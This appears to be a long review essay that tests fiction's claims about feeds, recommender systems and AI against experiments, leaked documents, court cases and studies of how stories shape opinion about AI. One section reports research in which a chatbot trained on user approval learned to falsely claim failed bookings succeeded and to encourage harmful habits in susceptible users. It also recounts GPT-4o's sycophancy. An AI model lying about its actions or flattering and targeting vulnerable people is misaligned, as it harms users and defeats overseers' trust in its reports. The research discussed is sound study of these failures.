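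Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The ranked feed contained more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. Moving users from the ranked to the chronological feed had little effect.

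The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, attributes the asymmetry to changes in whom users followed. People on the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the researchers switched the ranking off, so the chronological feed showed them posts from the same activists.

This can explain much of the Meta result, but not all of the difference between the studies, because Piccardi and colleagues' participants were also long-standing users of a ranked feed and their feelings still changed. A feed's content seems to matter more than whether an algorithm ranks it. The people who started on X's chronological feed had also chosen that setting, so they may differ from other users. The direction of the shift reflects X's ranking in 2023 and could be different on another platform or in another year.

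A shift of 4.7 points means that about one person in 21 changed their answer, and the researchers detected no change in party allegiance. That is closer to the slight change Jaron Lanier describes in *The Social Dilemma* than to Ben's arrest. The popular idea that YouTube's recommendations pull people step by step towards extreme videos also overstates their effect. Milli and colleagues cite later research which found that viewers often reach extreme channels through links on other sites and channels they already subscribe to.

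All these experiments could miss an effect on the whole platform. If a ranking rewards hostile posts, people may write more of them, and chronological feeds will then contain more of them too. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change what everyone else posts. The true effect of ranking on politics could therefore be larger than the effect measured in any experiment on individuals, although no one has measured by how much.

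### Software that learns to manipulate

In *Avogadro Corp*, a tool for improving emails begins to deceive people because deception works. The conspiracy videos discussed earlier raised a similar worry about feeds. Carroll and colleagues (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) trained recommender systems on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. Both studies found that the systems could learn to shift those tastes to get more engagement. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial feed to see whether it would do the same.

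Chatbots are easier to study, because anyone can train a small one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The chatbot talked with simulated users, also language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained it to make the approved kinds of reply more likely, then collected new conversations and repeated the process several times.

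Researchers built situations in which a bad reply could win approval. In one, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to dislike hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, people with problems such as drug use wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot had no instruction to deceive anyone, and the training method found these replies only by trying random variations and keeping the ones users liked.

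Assuming that every user approves is crude, so Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible in the conversations about personal problems. The chatbot learned to identify these users from what it knew about them. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

A hypothetical example shows why training can lead to this. Suppose susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 20% of the time, while other users approve of harmful encouragement 5% of the time and honest advice 80% of the time.

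| What the chatbot does | Share of all replies that users approve |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 6.7% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2%, honest advice for the rest | 80.2% |

The targeted approach performs best. A company that tracked only average approval would see a rise of 1.4 points, which looks like a modest product improvement.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce it, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, yet the chatbot did better on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk people out of travelling in ways that were subtler than lying and harder for a reviewer to object to, such as asking whether they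 really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

The study's obvious weakness is that its users are simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people give feedback in this way, which seems plausible. They also trained over conversations of up to ten steps, where manipulation should bring more reward, but harm did not increase much, which they attribute to unstable training. CelestAI in *Friendship Is Optimal* plans much further ahead than their chatbot.

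A real product went wrong in a related way a few months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and within three days it began to withdraw the update. The model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with whatever they said. Users posted replies in which it praised absurd business plans and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal that held flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

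OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It does show that feedback from real users can reward replies that are bad for them, and that ordinary tests can miss the problem. Unlike the simulated chatbot, GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone, so people noticed within days. If it had flattered only 2% of its users, most of the people who posted about it online would not have seen the flattery.

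Later research found that the problem didn't end with the withdrawal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared the replies of 11 leading models with human ones and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, a flattering chatbot left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Because people prefer the flattery that harms them, a company has a commercial reason to leave some of it in.

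OpenAI has also estimated the size of one group that may be at risk. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT treats them differently. The evidence for targeted manipulation still comes from simulations, although general flattery has been found in products that people use every day.

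### One algorithm in control

Kartheiser's three operators decide what Ben sees, and in *QualityLand* TheShop's system decides what Peter wants. If an algorithm controls events so completely, removing it should remove the harm. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried removing it from a simulated social network in *Can We Fix Social Media?*.

Researchers created 500 simulated users, each played by a language model with a description based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey. The users could post about news headlines, repost each other's posts and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, the network had three familiar problems. Only about 8% of the links involving Democrats or Republicans crossed party lines, the top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan users attracted slightly more followers.

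This platform used a simple kind of engagement ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg describe it as having no recommendation algorithms. Half of each user's timeline consisted of heavily reposted posts by people they didn't follow. A variant that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test of a feed without such algorithms. In that variant, followers were much more evenly spread. The most popular user had 56 on average instead of 203, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one person has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But the two parties remained as separate as before, and the link between extreme views and influence became stronger.

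They attribute this to reposting, which both spreads a post and builds the network. People repost what provokes them, and some of their followers discover the author and start to follow them, which determines what those followers see next. None of this requires a ranking formula. The best of the six remedies they tested favoured posts that showed empathy and reasoning, but it raised the share of cross-party links only to about 13% and concentrated attention on fewer posts.

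Törnberg has since helped to show that a good part of the division came from how researchers describe the simulated users. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, reran the same kind of simulation with four language models while deleting sentences from the descriptions. A typical full description said that the user was a strong Democrat, had voted for Joe Biden, loved scientists and hated Donald Trump. With full descriptions, almost no links crossed party lines. When the researchers deleted the party label and the loves and hates but kept the users' ideology and views on issues, the share of cross-party links rose towards the 21.5% that another study had measured among American legislators on Twitter. For the simulated Democrats, the share came close to that figure only when the researchers also deleted their past votes.

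A survey records where someone stands on a question but not how much they care about it. A language model given the answer as a sentence about itself may act on it all the time, while real people forget about politics for hours. Michailidis and colleagues warn that even their closest matches prove little, because no single version of the descriptions fitted all the real-world figures. They also kept the platform's design fixed, so they didn't test whether ranking matters.

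The errors could also run the other way. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) observes that simulated users often drift towards agreement, because developers train language models to be agreeable. The blogger ncase thought that the two biases might roughly cancel out, which is possible but hard to check. The title of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) fairly summarises how far such results can be trusted before other researchers have varied the set-up.

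Observations of real platforms support a weaker version of the conclusion. ncase points out that Bluesky and Truth Social have chronological feeds by default and are still full of political hostility. But the Twitter audit found that engagement ranking added hostility beyond what came from the accounts people followed. Users' choices and the ranking both contribute to the hostility, and on X they also reinforce each other, since the ranking led people to follow activists whose posts then reached them even without it.

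Creators and advertisers also shape feeds, but they get little attention in the control room scenes of *The Social Dilemma*. ncase describes creators who change their videos to suit the ranking, using tacky thumbnails in mild cases and outrage or lies in worse ones. A company's payments can lead creators to make such videos even if the company doesn't want them. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman reports that Aengus Bridgman of McGill University recently traced many YouTube videos supporting Alberta's independence from Canada to a network of AI-generated channels. The channels had 40 million views and appeared to exist to make money. Bridgman estimates that 75% of the traffic on sites such as X supported secession, but about three-quarters of voters rejected it in the referendum. Feeds can be a poor guide to what people believe, although this case can't show how the vote would have gone without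 the videos.

### What companies know

Esther in *The Company Man* knows that the video app harms children, and the founders in *The Circle* are too sure of their mission to care. Researchers rarely get to see inside real companies, so evidence of what staff know about such harms depends on leaks and lawsuits. Much of this material shows that staff knew something, but that their knowledge was incomplete.

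Some people inside technology companies raised concerns early. In 2013, Tristan Harris gave his colleagues at Google a presentation urging them to respect people's attention. Documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 included an internal Facebook slide from 2019 stating that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most other issues more of them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both claims rely on girls' self-reports, which can't establish that Instagram caused the problem.

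Records from TikTok are more specific about habit. In October 2024, American states sued the company, and faulty redactions in Kentucky's complaint let reporters read the hidden passages. According to the complaint, TikTok found that a user was likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos, which can take less than 35 minutes. TikTok also had a tool that reminded teenagers to stop after an hour, and its own test found that the tool reduced their average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107. The company accused the states of quoting selectively, but it is hard to see how missing context would explain so small a reduction, since TikTok had publicly presented the tool as a protection for young people.

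A court filing against Meta, made public in November 2025, described a 2020 company study called Project Mercury. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the research and didn't publish it. The plaintiffs say Meta buried evidence of harm, while Meta says the study's method was flawed because participants already expected Facebook to be bad for them. That objection is partly fair, since participants knew they had given up Facebook, but Meta could still have run a better study.

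On 24 March 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial, and both remaining defendants rejected the verdict. Her case was a test for many similar claims, in which lawyers argue that features such as endless scrolling are product defects. That argument matters because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

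A negligence verdict means that a company should have taken more care and that its failure to do so was a substantial cause of one person's harm. It doesn't establish how many other users were similarly harmed. The New Mexico jury's finding is closer to the plots in which a company hides what it knows.

Regulators have concentrated on design. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive features, and said TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks they posed to users, including children. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can respond to it. California passed a law in 2024 that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and in September 2025 a federal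 appeals court let most of it stand.

These cases resemble fiction more closely than the experiments on beliefs do. They also show that employees whose job is to look for harm are often the first to learn of it, and that the important decisions come later, when someone compares their findings with growth figures. Novels tend to leave this process out. Facebook's staff built a model to demote posts that users thought bad for the world, OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and people inside Meta ran Project Mercury.

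### How accurate the stories are

Fiction is most reliable about companies' motives and least reliable about how strongly their software influences people. Companies do measure engagement and earn money from it, and some have continued after their own staff found reasons for concern. *The Company Man* is more realistic because its harm is plausible and its characters' excuses resemble those in real documents, whereas *The Social Dilemma* and *The Every* depend on software that nearly always succeeds in influencing people. "Sort by Controversial" is no longer as remote from real systems as it was in 2018, because software that writes its own messages and learns from approval now exists. However, that software's best-documented fault so far is agreeing with people rather than provoking fights.

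| Claim | What fiction gets right | What it exaggerates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds show people what they wouldn't choose | Twitter's ranking chose angrier political tweets, which users wanted less | How unwelcome the rest is: users slightly preferred ranked tweets overall | Users' own choices, which can also produce a one-sided feed |
| Feeds change beliefs | Changes to X's feed moved some opinions and feelings within weeks | Speed and size: a few points, with no detectable change of party | Accounts that people go on following, and creators who write for the ranking |
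| The software learns to manipulate | Training on approval can produce flattery in real products and deception in simulations | Long-range planning and near-perfect success | Users who reward flattery, and product teams that rely on average scores |
| One algorithm is in control | Ranking adds hostility and concentrates attention | The idea that removing it would end division | Reposting, creators paid by the view, and advertisers whose money pays them |
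| The company knows | Internal research found warning signs, and a jury found that Meta misled the public | How certain and united the people inside are | Staff who raise concerns, disputed studies, and managers who weigh them against growth |

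## Experiments on what stories do to views of AI

To find out whether a story changes people's views of AI, researchers need to randomly assign some people to the story and others to something else, then compare the two groups. Few have done this with fiction about AI. More have tested headlines, articles or differences in wording. These experiments show how easily views of AI change, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of novels and films.

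*Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* (Wimmer, Richter and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that the word "fiction" usually combines. Narrativity is the degree to which a text tells a connected story about characters. Fictionality depends on whether the author presents the story as invented. A news report about a man arrested after a faulty face match is a narrative but not fiction. *Avogadro Corp* is both, and a list of headlines about AI is mostly neither.

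### Narrative transportation

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. A transported reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the plot, and she no longer feels distant from it. The psychologist Richard Gerrig developed the idea in 1993, and Melanie Green and Timothy Brock made it central to a theory of persuasion in 2000.

The theory holds that stories persuade mainly because absorbed readers stop arguing with them. An essay claiming that machines will deceive their owners prompts readers to look for counterexamples, but someone watching a film in which a machine deceives its owner is wondering whether the owner will notice in time, and stopping to argue would spoil the film. Imagined events can also feel a little like personal experience, which people trust more than claims. Identification, in which a person takes on a character's point of view, is a related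 process that psychologists usually treat separately.

The theory therefore predicts that the people most absorbed in a story will move furthest towards what it implies, and that knowing the story is invented will only partly protect them. The effect may also last. In 2007 Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported that the persuasive effects of fictional stories grew over time. One explanation is that people forget the source of an idea sooner than the idea itself, as Max Harms did with his false fact about Disney World.

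Science fiction may influence readers' beliefs less than realistic stories do. In 2014, David Rapp and colleagues found that readers used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than information from a story in an ordinary setting. Readers may find it easier to keep a strange world separate from their own. If so, a near-future story like *The Company Man* could influence people more than a story about a war with robots, though nobody has compared them.

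Psychologists measure transportation with a questionnaire. A short version has six statements, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally", which people rate from 1 to 7.

### A film about a helpful robot

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, tested a full-length film. They analysed 56 social science students, after excluding anyone who already knew either film or missed the second survey. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which three journalists investigate a man who says he has invented a time machine. The second film was a good control because it had no robots but was about as long, came out the same summer and had the same public rating. Students found the two films about equally absorbing,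 with average transportation scores of 5.18 and 5.21.

The students answered questions on five-point scales right after the film and again about 16 days later. The main outcome was their willingness to use a service robot, for themselves in old age or for relatives. The robot film raised it by an estimated 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. The difference was 0.12 at the follow-up, and neither result was detectably different from zero.

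The film did make students feel that they understood such robots. They rated "concept clarity" 1.00 point higher than the control group did, and still 0.97 higher two weeks later. This is the best evidence that AI fiction can have a lasting effect on viewers, but the scale measured how clear the robots seemed, with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". People who have just watched a film about a robot looking after an old man will probably agree with that. The researchers did not ask whether real robots can do those chores.

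Appel and colleagues argue that the film worked indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robots also tended to see them as compatible with their own principles (0.38 points for each point of clarity), and those who did were more willing to use one (0.79 points for each point of compatibility). Multiplying the steps gives

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

as the gain in willingness along this path. But the total gain was only 0.16, and the film's direct effect, outside all these paths, was 0.03. The remaining paths must therefore have lowered willingness by about 0.17. The researchers suggest that understanding a new technology can also put people off it. Chance decided only which film each student saw, so the later steps are correlations. A student who already liked gadgets might score high on all three scales.

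Students who were more absorbed in the film were not more affected by it, contrary to the theory's main prediction, but with 56 people the study could have detected only a strong relationship. The robot in this film is a friend, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a dangerous machine created through human arrogance might make people less willing to use one.

### Killer robots

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty to ban them call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using film monsters to frighten the public. Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found in a survey that support for a ban campaign was the same whichever name she used. She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, not the label.

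Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that opinion does depend on context. In his research, support rose when the survey presented the weapons as more necessary. Both results can be true, because people have a reason to change their minds when they learn of a military need for a weapon, but not when they only hear a nickname for it.

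Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested whether science fiction explained the opposition. Their experiment appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018, and they summarised it for Good Authority, a political science website. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of successful films and television series, several with killer robots in them, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered it afterwards. They also compared the label "killer robots" with a more neutral term.

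Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, but this is only a correlation, because nobody had assigned them to watch films. The reminder did strengthen opposition among the heaviest viewers. This is an experimental result, but it applies to a small group, and researchers who examine several subgroups are more likely to find an effect in one of them by chance. Young and Carpenter describe the effect among fans as strong but give no figure in their summary.

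Young and Carpenter conclude that science fiction affects people's views of autonomous weapons only after deep immersion in the genre, and that a passing reference to the Terminator does little. That is plausible, since a reminder can only bring back stories a person already knows. But almost every American may have absorbed the idea of a killer robot before the survey, including the respondents they asked about films last. In that case, films could have had a large effect on the whole population years earlier, and a reminder would add nothing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

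Young and Carpenter also found that few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. This counts against the claim that campaigners created the fear, but people don't always know where their ideas came from.

Experiments can also miss an effect by measuring the wrong opinion. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, though not on stories about AI. They found no evidence that the stories reduced trust in politics, as conventional wisdom had led them to expect, but the stories did make people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Researchers studying AI fiction mostly ask people how worried they are, and almost never ask what they think is acceptable to do about an AI company they consider dangerous.

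### Short stories about AI harm

Tabi Ward led a larger experiment on very short narratives for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues described it in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. They used ChatGPT to draft stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited them to be similar in length and tone. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics about many. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

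Concern rose after every story, but stories about a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more on the researchers' scale (standard error 0.03). Readers also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06. The 0.06-point difference is statistically significant but very small. It supports the claim that a story about one person worries readers slightly more than the same problem presented in figures. The rise after every story is harder to interpret, because people who rate their concern before and after reading about an AI disaster can easily guess what the researcher is looking for.

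The most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only invented story, describing a hypothetical future event, while the others came from news reports. The stories also differed in subject, so the result doesn't show that fiction is more compelling than fact. A nerve agent would probably alarm people more than a biased camera, even in a true report. To isolate the effect of invention, researchers would have to give two groups the same story and tell only one group that it was true.

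Ward and her colleagues recommend vivid stories to anyone who wants to raise concern. They admit that this is difficult for existential risk, which has no victims yet, and they take no position on whether more concern would be good. They cite the television series *Chernobyl* as a story that may have made people too afraid of nuclear power. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post warned that the result is easy to overgeneralise and that very specific stories about AI takeover seem to backfire.

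### Do doomsday stories distract people?

The strongest public complaint about stories of AI catastrophe is that they draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Critics argue that politicians, journalists and the public have limited time, and that a story about human extinction takes up more of it than one about a biased hiring program because it is more exciting. As a result, they say, problems such as discrimination, false information and lost jobs get less action than they need. Some add that technology companies benefit, because a debate about imaginary future machines draws scrutiny away from their current products.

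The title of a 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's phrase for such talk, "fearmongering narratives", and disputes its conclusion. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture in particular. One said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The Royal Society had a similar worry about humanoid robots.

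Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument about public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 British people in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content and not in style.

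Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

If existential headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the ratings changed after people read the headlines. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, adjusted for the number of tests.

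| What people judged about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
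| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly not due to chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, as the distraction argument predicts, but it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce this fall. Its participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

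This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. If anything, a warning about one danger from AI may make people a little more willing to believe in others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further. It treats the distraction claim as untrue and objects to Hoes's phrase for existential risk, "sci-fi doom". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

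The careful version is right, because the original argument was also about newspaper space, research money and governments' time, which are all limited. A survey participant can give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon can't hold two full hearings. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the separate ratings. Testing the rest of the argument would require tracking budgets, laws and news coverage over time.

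Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also used headlines rather than fiction. Five headlines take a minute or two to read and have no characters or plot, so narrative transportation has little chance to work. The experts who blamed popular culture were thinking of films that people remember for decades. A long film about a rogue machine might distract viewers more than a headline, or it might make them more alert to AI in general. The experiments can't settle this, but they put the burden of proof on those who assume distraction.

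### Articles, arguments and wording

Longer nonfiction can change opinion more than headlines can. In May 2024 researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom first read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. The risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by an average of 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, compared with people who had read only a definition of AI. The benefits article raised them by 0.40. The risk article increased support for federal regulation by 0.21.

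The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they could not filter the control group this way because it had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient than the control group, which could have affected their answers. Even so, the contrast with shorter messages is large. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, 55% of people who read a one-sentence warning that AI could end humanity favoured developing it, compared with 58% of those who did not read the warning.

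A live event can also change people's views. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, interviewed Nate Soares there in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 people answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimated probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

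| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Average change in estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

The pattern fits the explanation that the talk mainly gave newcomers arguments they hadn't heard. The decline among experts comes from two people. The event had no control group, its audience chose to come to a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported the results. The comparison leaves out half of the 180 people in the room. Some of the rise may also reflect politeness or the mood in the room, although the answers were anonymous.

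Critics of AI journalism often worry that verbs such as "think" and "decide" lead readers to imagine a mind inside the software, as *The Social Dilemma* does with actors in a control room. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommender systems. Half the packets used human terms, and the other half had the same content without them. For example, one version called recommender systems "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other described algorithms that companies use to make predictions. Of the 815 people who passed a reading test, 718 read one of these four packets.

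Hou and colleagues compared how much people's views changed on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it is good for society. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on one. For recommender systems alone, it favoured no difference on 10 and was inconclusive on three.

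The remaining 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety tests. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The change in opinion of AI's effect on society was about 147,000 times as probable if the packet had an effect as if it had none. The factor for safety tests was about 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether these readers became more worried about losing control of AI, a central fear in such articles. Their views on how responsible users and developers are for harm hardly changed.

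The Doomsday readers also used slightly more human terms for AI when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is about 2.7, and the same paper calls a factor of 2.9 weak. Overall, its results fit those on autonomous weapons, in that what a text reports about a technology affects people more than its vocabulary does. But stories humanize a machine much more than a verb does, by giving it a voice, a name and a motive, and Hou and colleagues did not test that.

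### Stories about the reader's own future

In two other experiments, participants helped to write the story. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a program that asks a person about their life, invents the start of a future event that affects them, and suggests short continuations as they write the rest. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither was about AI risk. In each experiment, one group wrote such a story in six or seven minutes, another read an expert's story on the same topic, and a third used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

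Writing about their own future made people feel the problem was closer to their lives than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effect on policy views was less consistent.

| Change in support for the policy | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with reading the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Compared with writing about something irrelevant | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

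If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 puts the average writer ahead of about 71% of those who read the expert's story, and a difference of 0.16 puts them ahead of about 56%. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the topics differ because Americans have already formed opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. People who knew less about a topic also tended to change more, as they did at Harvard. Public opinion on AI risk is probably in between. Most people have heard of it, but few have thought about the details, and a story may influence them more than it would someone who has followed the debate for years.

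Their results also complicate the theory of transportation. When the researchers controlled for how close the topic felt to a person's own life, writing the story didn't increase transportation, and closeness explained far more of the change in policy views than transportation did. These are correlations, but they suggest that recognising one's own life in a story may matter more than being absorbed in it. If the same is true of films, viewers should find Ben's family in *The Social Dilemma* more persuasive than Skynet.

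Detail had mixed effects. The story about science funding included a 14-month wait to see a specialist, which some participants praised for making the problem concrete and others rejected as unrealistic. One participant found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed scenario seem likelier than it is, but a detail can also give a sceptical reader something specific to disbelieve. Some writers also became so involved in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. A novel about one victim of a platform could likewise leave readers sorry for the victim but no clearer about what the company should do differently.

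### Comparing the effects

The experiments use different scales, so one rough way to compare them is to express each change as a share of its scale's full range.

| What people saw or did | What changed | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film about a robot carer | Willingness to use one | +0.16 on 1–5 | 4%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Film about a robot carer | Feeling of understanding such robots | +1.00 on 1–5 | 25% |
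| Five existential-risk headlines | AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe | +0.25 to +0.28 on 1–5 | 6–7% |
| Mock article on AI's benefits | Expected effects of AI on daily life | +0.40 on 1–7 | 7% |
| Mock article on AI's risks | Expected effects of AI on daily life | −0.80 on 1–7 | 13% |
| Talk and discussion at Harvard | Estimated probability of catastrophe | +6.4 points on 0–100 | 6%, with no control group |

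The comparison is crude, because answers to some questions vary more and are harder to shift than answers to others. It also doesn't show that fiction is weaker than journalism. Expressed in the same way, the range of uncertainty around the film's effect on willingness runs from about −8% to +16%, which includes every rise in the table except the film's own effect on students' feeling of understanding. If answers varied as much as they did among the students, Appel and colleagues would have needed about 220 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point effect like that of the headlines. They had fewer than 30, which was reasonable for a two-hour session with volunteers but too few to measure a small effect.

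None of these experiments used fiction about feeds or companies that compete for attention, and no participants read *Feed* or *The Circle* or watched *The Social Dilemma*. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence of how such stories affect people's understanding of engagement optimisation. The nearest material was an explanatory packet on recommender systems used by Hou and colleagues.

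### What the designs cannot show

The experiments were also brief. Apart from the feature film, participants spent minutes or about an hour on a text or a talk, and only Appel and colleagues questioned people again weeks later. A person who watches twenty films about hostile machines between the ages of ten and thirty has a very different experience. Surveys can compare such people with others, but they can't assign people to that experience.

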